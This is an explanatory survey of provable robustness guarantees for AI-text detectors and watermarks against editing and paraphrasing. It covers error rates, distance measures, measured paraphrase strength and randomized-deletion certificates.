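# Provable Robustness of Machine-Text Detectors and Watermarks to Editing and Paraphrasing

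## Detectors, watermarks and what a guarantee promises

Machine-text detection tries to determine whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools, employers, scientific conferences and online platforms use detection software, and the results influence decisions about individual people, as Dugan, McDougall and colleagues note in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). There are two main kinds. A human-versus-machine detector classifies a text as human-written or model-written from the text alone. A watermark verifier uses a secret key to test whether a text carries a signal that a model's provider planted during generation.

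Detectors and watermarks can both fail when someone rewords the text. Much of the research consists of new attacks and repairs, but since about 2023 a smaller body of work has tried to prove what a detector or verifier will do when an adversary edits or paraphrases the text. Researchers use the word "provable" for at least four kinds of statement, and a reader who confuses them will expect far too much from a guarantee.

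### Scoring a finished text

A detector handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and returns a number, the score. Higher scores here mean more machine-like. Many detectors compute the score by running the text through a reference language model and checking how well that model would have predicted it. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token, in light of the tokens before it, then for a text of L tokens

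log perplexity = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one tenth, the text's perplexity is 10. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because language models favour likely words. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that the median perplexity of machine text was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text.

A detector that relies on perplexity alone is easy to fool, even by accident. *DACTYL* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 wrote a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist, and two well-known detectors failed to identify them as machine text. Words that rarely occur together raise perplexity, whether a person or a model wrote them. The Binoculars detector, which its designers tried on this example, divides log perplexity by a measure of how surprising one language model's predictions are to another. An odd subject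 should raise both numbers, so the ratio depends less on the prompt.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of labelled human and machine text. They also output a score, though they may not compute perplexity.

### Planting a signal

Because the provider controls generation, it can use a watermark to add a difference between machine and human text instead of relying on one that already exists. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, describe a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. The first draws a secret key, the second uses the key and a prompt to generate text, and the third uses the key to check whether any given text carries the mark. In the scheme Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, the key divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and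 a "red" list, the generator makes green tokens slightly more likely, and the verifier counts them.

Unlike the detector, the verifier tests only whether a text came from a model using a particular key. Models from other companies don't leave that mark, so a negative result is not evidence of a human author (Southern, 2026, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*). The question is now practical because Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models will carry a watermark in their choice of words (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). OpenAI followed in October with a plan to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

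### Thresholds and error rates

The program flags every text that scores above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and the true positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags. For a watermark verifier, these are the shares of unwatermarked and watermarked texts it flags. As an example, consider a crude detector that has only three possible scores and is tested on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts.

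| Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 100 |
| Middle | 190 | 200 |
| High | 10 | 700 |

If the detector flags only high scores, it catches 70% of the machine texts (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of the human texts (its false positive rate). If it also flags middle scores, these rates rise to 90% and 20%. Choosing the threshold is more a decision about harm than about statistics. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first set the highest error rate it will tolerate, and they test a 0.5% cap on false positives.

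AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random machine text scores above a random human text, with a tie counting as half, so random guessing would get 0.5. The table yields a million pairs of one human and one machine text. The machine text scores higher in 853,000 of them and ties in 125,000, so the AUROC is 0.853 + 0.0625, or about 0.92.

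A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor true positive rate at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. Suppose rewording moves the 100 low-scoring machine texts up to the middle, and 100 of the high-scoring ones down to it. The AUROC rises to about 0.96, while detection at a 1% false positive rate falls from 70% to 60%. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found the same effect in a real detector, Binoculars. After they ran machine texts through a paraphrasing model, its AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its true positive rate at a threshold set for 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%.

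The probability that a flagged text is machine-written depends on how common machine text is, as well as on the detector's error rates. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written. A detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the machine essays and 495 of the human ones, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written.

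### Four statements that all count as "provable"

The least demanding guarantee bounds false positives over a population of human texts:

> For a human text drawn at random from the population, the probability that the detector flags it is at most α.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) obtains such a bound for any detector through conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by rank. For example, a detector might score 1,000 human texts and use the 991st-lowest score as its threshold. If the next human text comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, ten of which lie above the threshold. The chance of a false accusation is therefore 10 in 1,001, just under 1%.

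The proof is short because it assumes that new text comes from the same source as the calibration texts, and the bound holds on average over that source. Shill and Nandi set thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary human documents, then inserted invisible characters into the human texts; a detector based on likelihood flagged 98% of them. RADAR, a trained detector, flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Writers can also differ from the calibration population. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it doesn't cover texts from a different source. The bound also doesn't limit how often a detector misses machine text, edited or not.

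A certificate concerns one text and quantifies over changes to it:

> The verdict on this text x is also the verdict on every text x′ in a stated set around x.

This guarantee covers a single text x and a set of changes to it, not a population. The set might hold every text within five token changes of x, and the certified radius is the largest distance at which the proof holds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explains that a certificate is sound but usually not complete. It is sound because, where it exists, no change in the set can flip the verdict. It is usually not complete because failing to certify a text does not show that an attack on it exists. Many methods also estimate the certificate from random samples, which leaves a small, adjustable probability that it is wrong.

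Sampling takes a lot of computation, and Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a method that needs less but gives a weaker guarantee. It allows some false certificates but bounds how often, on average over future inputs, it approves a text or image whose verdict an adversary has flipped. In one test on images, it cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the model to one. But for someone contesting a verdict on their own essay, a bound on the average over other people's inputs is much less useful than a proof about that essay.

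Watermark theorems usually put the probability somewhere else again, in the key:

> For any adversary who makes fewer than η edits, the verifier still flags the edited text with probability at least 1 − ε, where the probability is over the random key and the text generated with it.

Here the guarantee is given before any text is generated, and an unlucky key or generation can break it with probability at most ε. Zhao and colleagues' definition instead starts from a text that the verifier flagged before editing, and η may vary with the text and the key. Guarantees also differ in what they assume the adversary knows. Christ and colleagues construct a scheme that withstands even an adversary who holds the key, though it relies on an unproven cryptographic conjecture. They still need to limit the edits, because a capable enough adversary could discard the text and write another.

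Watermarks have their own guarantee about false positives, called soundness, which says that for any fixed text written without the key, the verifier will almost never flag it under a randomly chosen key. This resembles the population bound but is stronger in one respect. The randomness is in the key, not the writer, so non-native speakers, lawyers and poets all get the same protection, and no representative sample of their prose is needed. The guarantee doesn't cover text written with knowledge of the key. Every useful key has some texts that the verifier flags, and somebody who has learned enough about the key can write one by hand. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, showed this for an early watermark after inferring part of its hidden pattern from the model's output.

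A verifier can also have a certificate for a single text. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) derives one from the margin by which the text's watermark score exceeds the detection threshold. If b edits cannot lower the score by that much, every version within b edits stays flagged. This guarantee is deterministic once the key and the text are fixed.

The last kind of theorem is a limit on everybody:

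> For every detector D, the AUROC of D is at most a number fixed by the distributions of human and machine text.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove a bound of this form that depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, however much computing power or training data it uses. The theorem does not establish the distance for any real model and group of writers. It also concerns performance averaged over texts, so it does not rule out certificates for individual texts. It is easy to build a detector that has an AUROC of 0.5 and a valid certificate for every text.

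### The detector that flags everything

A program that answers "machine" to every input is perfectly robust. Its verdict stays the same however a text is changed, even if every word is replaced, so the certificate always holds and the certified radius has no limit. But on the 2,000 texts of the earlier example, its true and false positive rates are both 100%, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all texts receive the same score.

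The same thing happens outside text. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), a study of neural networks whose outputs can change only slowly with their inputs, observes that a classifier that always predicts the same class has the highest average certifiable robustness for that class. A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, even if the verdict is wrong. If a detector wrongly flags a human author's text as machine-written, a certificate for that verdict means only that light editing will not change it.

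A common remedy is to measure verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier both gets right and certifies. The flag-everything program then scores 50% on the balanced set. The remedy fails if a study tests only machine texts, because the same program then scores 100%. A certified detection rate therefore means little unless the study also reports the false positive rate.

### Certificates and measured success rates

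Most published robustness figures come from running known attacks and reporting how often the detector or verifier still gives the right answer, so they are not certificates. They can still be more useful to a buyer than many theorems. For example, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's verifier catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives, and that detection falls to 17% once a quarter of the words change.

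But a measured rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Epoch AI, a research group, tried the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 297 passages that models wrote from plain prompts, and each missed at most two. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%. The group did not test paraphrasing tools. Detection rates can also fall when the data changes, even if nobody is trying to evade the detector. A classifier that Dugan and colleagues trained caught 98.9% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate on familiar data, but only 53.2% on an unfamiliar test set.

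Attacks also improve. One watermark's designers had tested it against the replacement of short spans. Sadasivan and colleagues then paraphrased the marked text repeatedly with another model, and the true positive rate, at 1% false positives, fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The earlier tests were sound, but they did not include repeated paraphrasing.

A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided that their result lies in the stated set. Exhaustive testing could not do this, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token text has about ten million neighbours that differ from it in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. Certificates are conservative, however. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes a classifier's true robustness as lying between two estimates, since tests against known attacks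 can overestimate it and certificates can underestimate it. A wide gap may mean that the detector is vulnerable to an undiscovered attack or only that the proof technique is imprecise, and the two estimates alone are not enough to tell which.

A proof covers the mathematics, but not necessarily the program that implements it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in an existing certifier for image classifiers. When the researchers exploited the bug, the certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% on 10,000 test images, but they found successful attacks within the supposedly safe distance on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

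## Edits and paraphrases as sets of permitted changes

A certificate covers a stated set of texts around the original, and researchers draw that set in several ways. The sets that are easiest to reason about leave out most rewording, while the set that matches the everyday idea of a paraphrase is hard to define. The differences already appear in a passage of 13 words:

> Engineers inspected the bridge on Monday. It is safe. Traffic can resume tomorrow.

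Take four changes to it:

- **Inserted word:** "The engineers inspected the bridge on Monday."
- **Moved sentence:** "Traffic can resume tomorrow" goes to the front.
- **Passive:** "The bridge was inspected by engineers on Monday."
- **Added "not":** "It is not safe."

The first three keep nearly the same meaning, but the fourth reverses the main claim. In the counts below, each word is one token, and punctuation and capitalization are ignored.

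### Synonym lists and Hamming distance

The narrowest of these sets comes from synonym lists. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the set holds every text that keeps each word or swaps it for one on its list. Even so, if 100 words of a 200-word text have four synonyms each, the set holds 5¹⁰⁰ texts, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. But a synonym set contains none of the four changes above. It would contain "Engineers checked the bridge" if "checked" is on the list for "inspected".

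The quality of the set depends on the synonym lists. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, took synonyms either from WordNet, a dictionary that ignores context, or from a language model that saw the surrounding text. They did not replace pronouns or prepositions, to avoid bad grammar, but still expected some errors in verb tense. A synonym may also have more tokens than the original word. For one of its tests, the watermarking study *CORE-BREW* (2026) allowed only replacements with the same number of tokens, which keeps the rest of the text aligned.

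Hamming distance needs no lists, because any token may replace any other. It counts the positions where two texts of equal length differ. Moving the last sentence of the bridge passage to the front gives a distance of 13, the maximum, because no word stays in its place. The other three changes alter the length, so Hamming distance is undefined for them. Comparing position by position anyway would not help, because inserting "The" at the front makes all 13 positions disagree. *Look It Up* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a watermark that hides a string of bits in a text, where one inserted token shifts every later bit.

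Ruling out insertions doesn't protect the meaning either. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" has a Hamming distance of 1.

The set of permitted changes also depends on the unit being counted. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) counts changed sentences instead of changed tokens, so the inserted word, the passive and the added "not" are each at distance 1. The moved sentence is outside the set because the study holds sentence order fixed.

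### Edit distance

Edit distance handles shifted positions by allowing insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The set of radius r around a text x is

B(x, r) = {x′ : at most r edits turn x into x′}.

The certification methods *RS-Del* (2023), *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) all use sets of this kind. When insertions, deletions and substitutions are all allowed, the distance is called Levenshtein distance. The definition can also restrict the operations, for example to substitutions and insertions if the adversary cannot delete. The distance may then depend on direction, because an adversary who can only delete can get from a long text to a shorter one but not back.

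The inserted word and the added "not" each take one edit. The passive takes five. "Inspected" and "on Monday" can stay, "engineers" becomes "the bridge was" (one substitution and two insertions), and "the bridge" becomes "by engineers" (two substitutions). The moved sentence takes eight because edit distance has no operation for moving a block, so the four words must be deleted from the end and reinserted at the front.

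So the change that reverses the meaning is tied with a trivial one as the smallest of the four, and any edit-distance set large enough to include the passive also includes the added "not". This would be a serious defect in a program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, because the "not" changes the right answer. It matters less for authorship, since one added word hardly changes who wrote a text. But it is still awkward for watermarks, because a certificate of radius 1 guarantees that the verifier will still attribute the passage to the model after somebody has reversed its claim about the bridge.

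A certificate can be useful even if its radius is small. Wang and colleagues found that two to six character edits, at most one per word, were enough to push most of the detectors they tested below chance on texts averaging about 120 tokens. A certificate covering six altered words would have ruled out that failure, provided its count allowed for a misspelled word splitting into several tokens.

### Distance between embeddings

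An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a token or a whole text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two texts, treated as vectors, a common measure of how far apart they lie is the cosine distance,

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

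A very crude embedding counts how often each word occurs. For the bridge passage, it consists of 13 ones and a zero for every other word in the vocabulary. Moving a sentence changes no count, so the distance is 0. Switching to the passive adds two new words and gives a distance of 0.069, while adding "not" gives only 0.036. Trained embeddings reflect order and context and would give other distances, but the definition doesn't require the "not" to be farther away than the passive. A certificate in this space covers a region of vectors, so checking whether it covers a particular rewording requires computing that rewording's embedding.

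Embeddings capture some similarity that edit counts miss. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to paraphrase watermarked texts and compared each paraphrase with its original using BERTScore, a similarity measure built on token embeddings, scaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. The paraphrases scored 0.63, while two answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13. But Wang and colleagues found that, at the same BERTScore, swapping single words harmed detection more than rewriting sentences did.

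### Texts that keep meaning and quality

The set that an adversary actually cares about holds all the texts that would serve the same purpose. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* uses two scores between 0 and 1 to describe it. Q(x, y) measures how good a response y is to a prompt x, and Sem(x, y, z) measures how well a text z keeps the meaning of y. With a minimum for each, the permitted set is

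{z : Q(x, z) ≥ q and Sem(x, y, z) ≥ s}.

If the scores are accurate, only this one of the five kinds of set can allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

| Change | Synonym lists | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Cosine distance, word counts | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | outside | none | 1 | 0.029 | yes |
| Moved sentence | outside | 13 | 8 | 0 | yes |
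| Passive | outside | none | 5 | 0.069 | yes |
| Added "not" | outside | none | 1 | 0.036 | no |

Accurate scores are hard to get because people disagree about how well a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), which introduced the paraphrasing model DIPPER, three annotators rated 60 paraphrases on this. All three chose the same point on the scale for only 28.3% of the pairs, though most disagreements were by a single point.

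Models are no more consistent at judging whether an edit preserves meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" for "roughly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. When nothing else changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. It wrongly approved 60 of 77 after another model had reworded the surrounding sentences, but only 1 of 78 when a short checklist was added to the prompt. Its judgment of "same meaning" therefore depended heavily on how the question was worded. The rewording may also have changed the meaning, since 20 of a sample of 24 rewrites showed a possible shift beyond the planted one.

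Even with perfect scores, the permitted set may be too large to protect. *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers* (2024) plants its watermark by rewording an existing text. The unmarked original has the same meaning as the marked version, so it belongs to the permitted set. A verifier that flagged the whole set would therefore flag the original too. Some later schemes tie the watermark to meaning instead of particular words, but they also have to limit which changes they permit.

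### How much real paraphrasers change

The most useful measurement comes from Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*. They instructed four small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) to reword texts while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and measured edit distance as a share of text length. The mean was 0.348 for machine texts, which averaged 237 words and were written by the same model that reworded them, and 0.602 for human texts, which averaged 297 words. A model seems to keep more of its own phrasing than of a person's.

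Perrone and Romano's figures are averages over many texts, and a different model rewording the machine text might change more of it. The share of a text that changed also depends on how the share is defined. The usual convention, which *FLAWS* (2025) spells out for a related measure, is to divide the number of edits by the length of the longer text. Under any convention, two texts are at least as many edits apart as their difference in length. The reworded machine texts had on average 0.887 times as many words as their sources, and the reworded human texts 0.798 times, so shortening alone accounts for changes of at least 11% and 20% respectively.

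Stronger models or blunter instructions can change more of the text. Kaliutau told Gemma 4 31B to reword every sentence but one in passages of 47 to 262 words. A matching program could still line up, in order, a median of 19% of the words outside the protected sentence. The program doesn't always find the best alignment, so the remaining 81% is not an edit distance, but it does suggest much heavier rewriting.

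Human paraphrasers vary at least as much. For *Triospect* (2026), five annotators revised 250 machine texts under instructions to change more than half of the content while keeping the meaning. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), two writers left enough of the watermark intact for the verifier to detect it reliably after about 250 tokens. Another writer reworded so heavily, and submitted so little text, that the verifier could not detect it reliably.

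Translation is the most extreme case. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* observes that translation changes essentially all tokens, so none of the watermarks it considers can survive. The French version of the bridge passage ("Des ingénieurs ont inspecté le pont lundi. Il est sûr. La circulation peut reprendre demain.") shares no words with the English and is 15 edits away from it, more than the number of words in the English.

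The same study found paraphrasing tests erratic. It paraphrased watermarked texts of about 500 tokens with DIPPER, which has separate controls for how much to change wording and order, and repeated this with different random seeds. The p-values (the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high) varied about four times as much as they did after random replacement of 30% of the tokens. The study concludes that random replacement is the more dependable test. It is steadier, but it can also be much easier. At a 1% false positive rate, one version of the MCmark watermark was detected in 39% of texts after 30% random replacement and 5% after DIPPER.

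### Paraphrasing more than once

An adversary can also paraphrase a text repeatedly. In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to paraphrase 100 short human-written texts ten times in succession. The cosine distance between embeddings of the original and the paraphrase was 0.064 after one round and 0.134 after ten. Meaning drifts over successive rounds, so a set that requires a fixed minimum similarity in meaning to the original might include the first paraphrase and exclude the tenth.

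The first round of paraphrasing changes the wording most. In a larger collection, where several models paraphrased machine-written sentences, the source and paraphrase shared 0.469 of their distinct words after one round and 0.423 after three. The share was 0.798 for human paraphrases of human sentences, but some of those came from PAWS, a collection that keeps the words and reorders them. *Sentence Smith* (2025) measured an overlap of 0.90 for PAWS pairs and 0.40 for paraphrases by ChatGPT.

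Zha and colleagues conclude that repeated paraphrasing shifts meaning but preserves the patterns of machine generation. Part of their evidence is that the reworded human texts stayed about 0.70 away from a set of machine texts throughout. This is weak evidence because that distance may mostly reflect different subjects. In another of their experiments, machine versions of the same human sentences were only 0.195 away. Their detector results are more persuasive. In comparisons of paired sentences, RADAR distinguished machine from human text with an AUROC of 0.910 before paraphrasing and 0.909 after three rounds. But Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on a language model's word probabilities, fell from 0.787 to 0.606, so not every detector measures whatever persists.

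### The scale for a 200-token text

If the shares that Perrone and Romano measured also hold for somewhat shorter texts, they translate into the following distances.

| Change to a 200-token text | Edits | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| One added "not" | 1 | 0.5% |
| Random replacement, as in common watermark tests | 20 to 60 | 10% to 30% |
| Average rewording of machine text by the same model | about 70 | 35% |
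| Average rewording of human text by a model | about 120 | 60% |
| Translation | about 200 | nearly 100% |

A certificate for a machine-written text would thus have to cover changes to about 35% of its tokens just to reach the average paraphrase in the milder case, and many more to cover most paraphrases. The radius also has an upper limit, because a radius of 200 edits around a 200-token text includes every text of up to 200 tokens. A detector that flagged the original text with that certificate would have to flag all of them.

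## Certificates from randomly deleting or masking words

Randomized smoothing can certify a text without testing each nearby edited version. It runs the base detector on thousands of copies of the text with words randomly deleted or masked, then takes a vote. If the deletion or masking usually removes an adversary's edits too, those edits can change the vote only by a limited amount, and a short calculation from that limit gives a certified radius.

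The experiments so far mostly concern spam, news and malware, but the proofs apply to any program that sorts texts into classes.

### The procedure

*RS-Del* introduced random deletion for malware detectors in 2023, and *CERT-ED* adapted it to ordinary prose a year later. With the sample sizes in *CERT-ED*, the steps are:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the text, deleting each word independently with a fixed probability, the deletion rate.
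2. Run the base detector on every copy. The class with the most votes becomes the smoothed detector's verdict.
3. Make 4,000 fresh copies, run the base detector on them as well, and count the votes for that verdict.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the verdict's true vote share, meaning its share over all possible copies.
5. Put this bound into a formula that gives the certified radius. If the bound is too low to guarantee a win, *RS-Del* abstains.

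The second batch of copies removes a bias. A class may win the first batch partly by luck, and reusing that batch's votes to estimate the class's share would then overstate it.

Sampling is necessary because a 228-word email has 2²²⁸ possible deletion patterns. If 3,824 of 4,000 sampled copies (95.6%) are classified as spam, the true share is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. In at most one sampling run in twenty, the bound comes out too high and the radius may be too large. Raising the confidence level lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.9993 at 95% to 0.9983 at 99.9% when all 4,000 copies agree.

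At a deletion rate of 90%, a 228-word email shrinks to about 23 scattered words. Detectors trained on intact text usually do badly on such fragments, so *CERT-ED* fine-tunes its base detector, the language model RoBERTa, on texts with words deleted.

### From synonyms to masks to deletions

The type of random change determines which edits the certificate can cover. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) randomly replaces words with synonyms from a list. Its certificate covers only substitutions from the synonym sets described in the previous section, not insertions, deletions or moves.

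RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a blank symbol. Its certificate covers texts within a limited Hamming distance of the original, so a limited number of words can be replaced with any others, but none can be inserted or deleted.

The bridge passage from the previous section shows why. Suppose the sampler keeps only four of its 13 words. Masking and deletion then produce different copies:

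> □ inspected □ □ □ Monday □ □ safe □ □ □ tomorrow
>
> inspected Monday safe tomorrow

Now an adversary puts "The" at the front. Masked copies of the new text have 14 places and those of the original have 13, so they can never match. Deletion leaves no blanks, so if the sampler deletes "The", the original text could also have produced the resulting copy. The two texts can also produce the same copy when the adversary removes or replaces a word. Random deletion alone is therefore enough to certify robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions.

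### Deriving the radius

Three quantities enter the formula:

- p is the deletion rate.
- μ is the verdict's vote share on the original text x.
- ν is the share the verdict needs to survive, which is one half for an ordinary majority between two classes.

Suppose the adversary substitutes r words and so turns x into x′. Make the copies in pairs, deleting the same positions from both texts. Each edited position disappears with probability p, so all r of them disappear with probability pʳ. The two copies are then identical, and the base detector must classify them alike. Only the other pairs, a share of 1 − pʳ, can disagree. Even if every one of those turns against the verdict,

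vote share on x′ ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ).

The verdict survives if the right-hand side is at least ν, which means that pʳ must be at least 1 + ν − μ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log p is negative, gives the largest safe number of substitutions:

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

If p = 0.9, μ = 0.95 and ν = 0.5, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. Five substitutions can lower the verdict's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, which leaves at least 0.54. A sixth could lower it to 0.48, which is below ν.

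A more decisive vote increases the radius very little. If every copy agrees (μ = 1), the fraction is log 0.5 / log 0.9 = 6.58, so the radius is 6. This is the largest possible radius at this deletion rate, regardless of the base detector's quality or the text's length.

No proof can raise this ceiling without more information about the base detector. Suppose a detector answers "spam" unless a copy contains the word "zebra". On an email without that word, the vote is unanimous, as it could also be with a sensible detector, so we can't tell the two apart from the votes on the original email. If the adversary replaces seven words with "zebra", the detector still answers "spam" only on copies that have lost all seven. Those are 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the copies, so the verdict changes.

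Insertions and deletions do less damage than substitutions. An adversary who only inserts r words leaves the verdict at least pʳμ of the vote, which allows six insertions in the example. An adversary who only deletes r words leaves it at least 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ, which allows 21. Deletion is the weakest attack because every copy of the shortened text is also a possible copy of the original, so the original vote already reflects it. (*RS-Del* counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so its formula for "insertions" is the one for an adversary who deletes.)

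For mixed edits, *RS-Del* matches the two texts along their longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily adjacent. It proves that, of any r edits, r substitutions are the worst case, so the formula for substitutions gives a valid radius for edit distance in general. The proof holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the detector and its source of randomness.

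The threshold ν can differ from one half. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, *RS-Del* had a median radius of 137 bytes over its test files. Letting "malicious" win with a smaller share of the votes raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. The largest possible radius, reached when the vote is unanimous, is log ν / log p, so a radius of 582 bytes requires ν to be about 0.05. But "benign" would then need 95% of the votes, which would limit its radius to 10 bytes.

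### How far the certificates reach on real text

*CERT-ED* tested deletion on spam and on two collections of unreliable news, LUN and SatNews. SatNews contains both satirical and genuine articles. Each cell below gives the median certified radius in words, followed by the accuracy on unedited texts. The ceilings follow from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | Spam (228 words on average) | LUN (270 words) | SatNews (385 words) |
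|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | none | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.2% |
| 80% | 3 | 3; 97.8% | 3; 98.9% | 2; 95.6% |
| 90% | 6 | 6; 97.8% | 6; 98.3% | 5; 93.2% |
| 95% | 13 | 10; 97.8% | 10; 96.1% | 8; 92.1% |
| 99% | 68 | 25; 84.2% | 19; 86.9% | 16; 85.8% |

The study's main results are a radius of 6 on spam and LUN, at a 90% deletion rate, and a radius of 8 on SatNews, at 95%. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on spam, 0.9 on LUN and about 2 on SatNews. These radii are between 2% and 3% of the average text's length, while the rewording of machine text described in the previous section changed about 35%.

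Both medians of 6 equal the largest radius that a 90% deletion rate allows. At least half of the texts already had that radius, so raising the median would have required a higher deletion rate rather than a better base detector. The 8 on SatNews is below the maximum of 13 there because the votes were not decisive enough.

At the 99% rate, the votes limit the radius everywhere. A 228-word email keeps only two or three words per copy, and the median spam radius of 25 corresponds to a vote share of only about 0.73. Accuracy is still 84%, which is surprising with so little text, but the detector makes about seven times as many mistakes as it did at the 95% rate.

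Short texts reach this point sooner. Items in AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, average 38 words. At a 99% deletion rate, about two thirds of the copies of such an item contain no words. Accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing at random among four topics. The best median radius on this collection was 3.

Length alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. IMDB film reviews are about as long as the spam emails, but at 90% deletion their median radius was only 2, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. *CERT-ED* suggests that sentiment often depends on single words such as "not". The evidence that a text is spam or unreliable news seems to be spread throughout it, so a random tenth of the words is usually enough to classify it.

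Malware files can lose far more of their content. In *RS-Del*, a deletion rate of 99.5% reduced accuracy only from 98.9% to 96.5% on one collection. The median radius was 137 bytes, one byte below the ceiling, but this was typically only 0.06% of a file. The ceiling does not depend on length, so longer inputs get larger radii only because they can tolerate more deletion.

Deletion gave similar or slightly larger radii than RanMASK on the longer texts and covered more kinds of edit. At a 90% deletion or masking rate, both methods had a median radius of 6 on spam and LUN. On AG-News, RanMASK's median was 4 and deletion's was 3, perhaps because the blanks preserve the positions of the few surviving words. Deletion is also faster because the copies are shorter. On one A100 graphics processor, *AdaptDel* measured about 3.3 seconds per spam email for CERT-ED's deletion method and 13.9 seconds for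 RanMASK.

The certificates can stop real attacks. In one example from *CERT-ED*, an attack program fooled an ordinary spam filter by inserting two words into an email. The smoothed filter had certified that email to a radius of 3, so those insertions could not have fooled it. In a larger test on spam, the word-substitution attack TextFooler cut an unsmoothed detector's accuracy from 97.6% to 36.2%, but the smoothed detector's accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 95.5%.

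These attack results probably overstate the smoothed detector's robustness somewhat, because the study limited each attack to ten minutes per text and counted unfinished attacks as failures. Every query to the smoothed detector required 100 runs of the base detector, which slowed the attacks. One attack, Clare, ran out of time on every SatNews article.

### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. At 90%, a 1,000-word article keeps 100 words per copy, probably more than the detector needs, and its radius still cannot exceed 6. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore lets the rate rise with the length L of the text:

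deletion rate = max(p₀, 1 − k/L).

Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the number of words that a long text keeps on average. For spam, p₀ was 90% and k was 23. An email of up to 230 words loses 90% of its words on average, one of 460 words loses 95%, and one of 2,300 words loses 99%.

The proof becomes harder because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. Identical copies can therefore have different probabilities under the two rates. *AdaptDel* bounds the change in the vote by finding the worst set of copies that could have produced the votes observed on the original. It then tries radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking every split of the edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions, until the verdict might fail.

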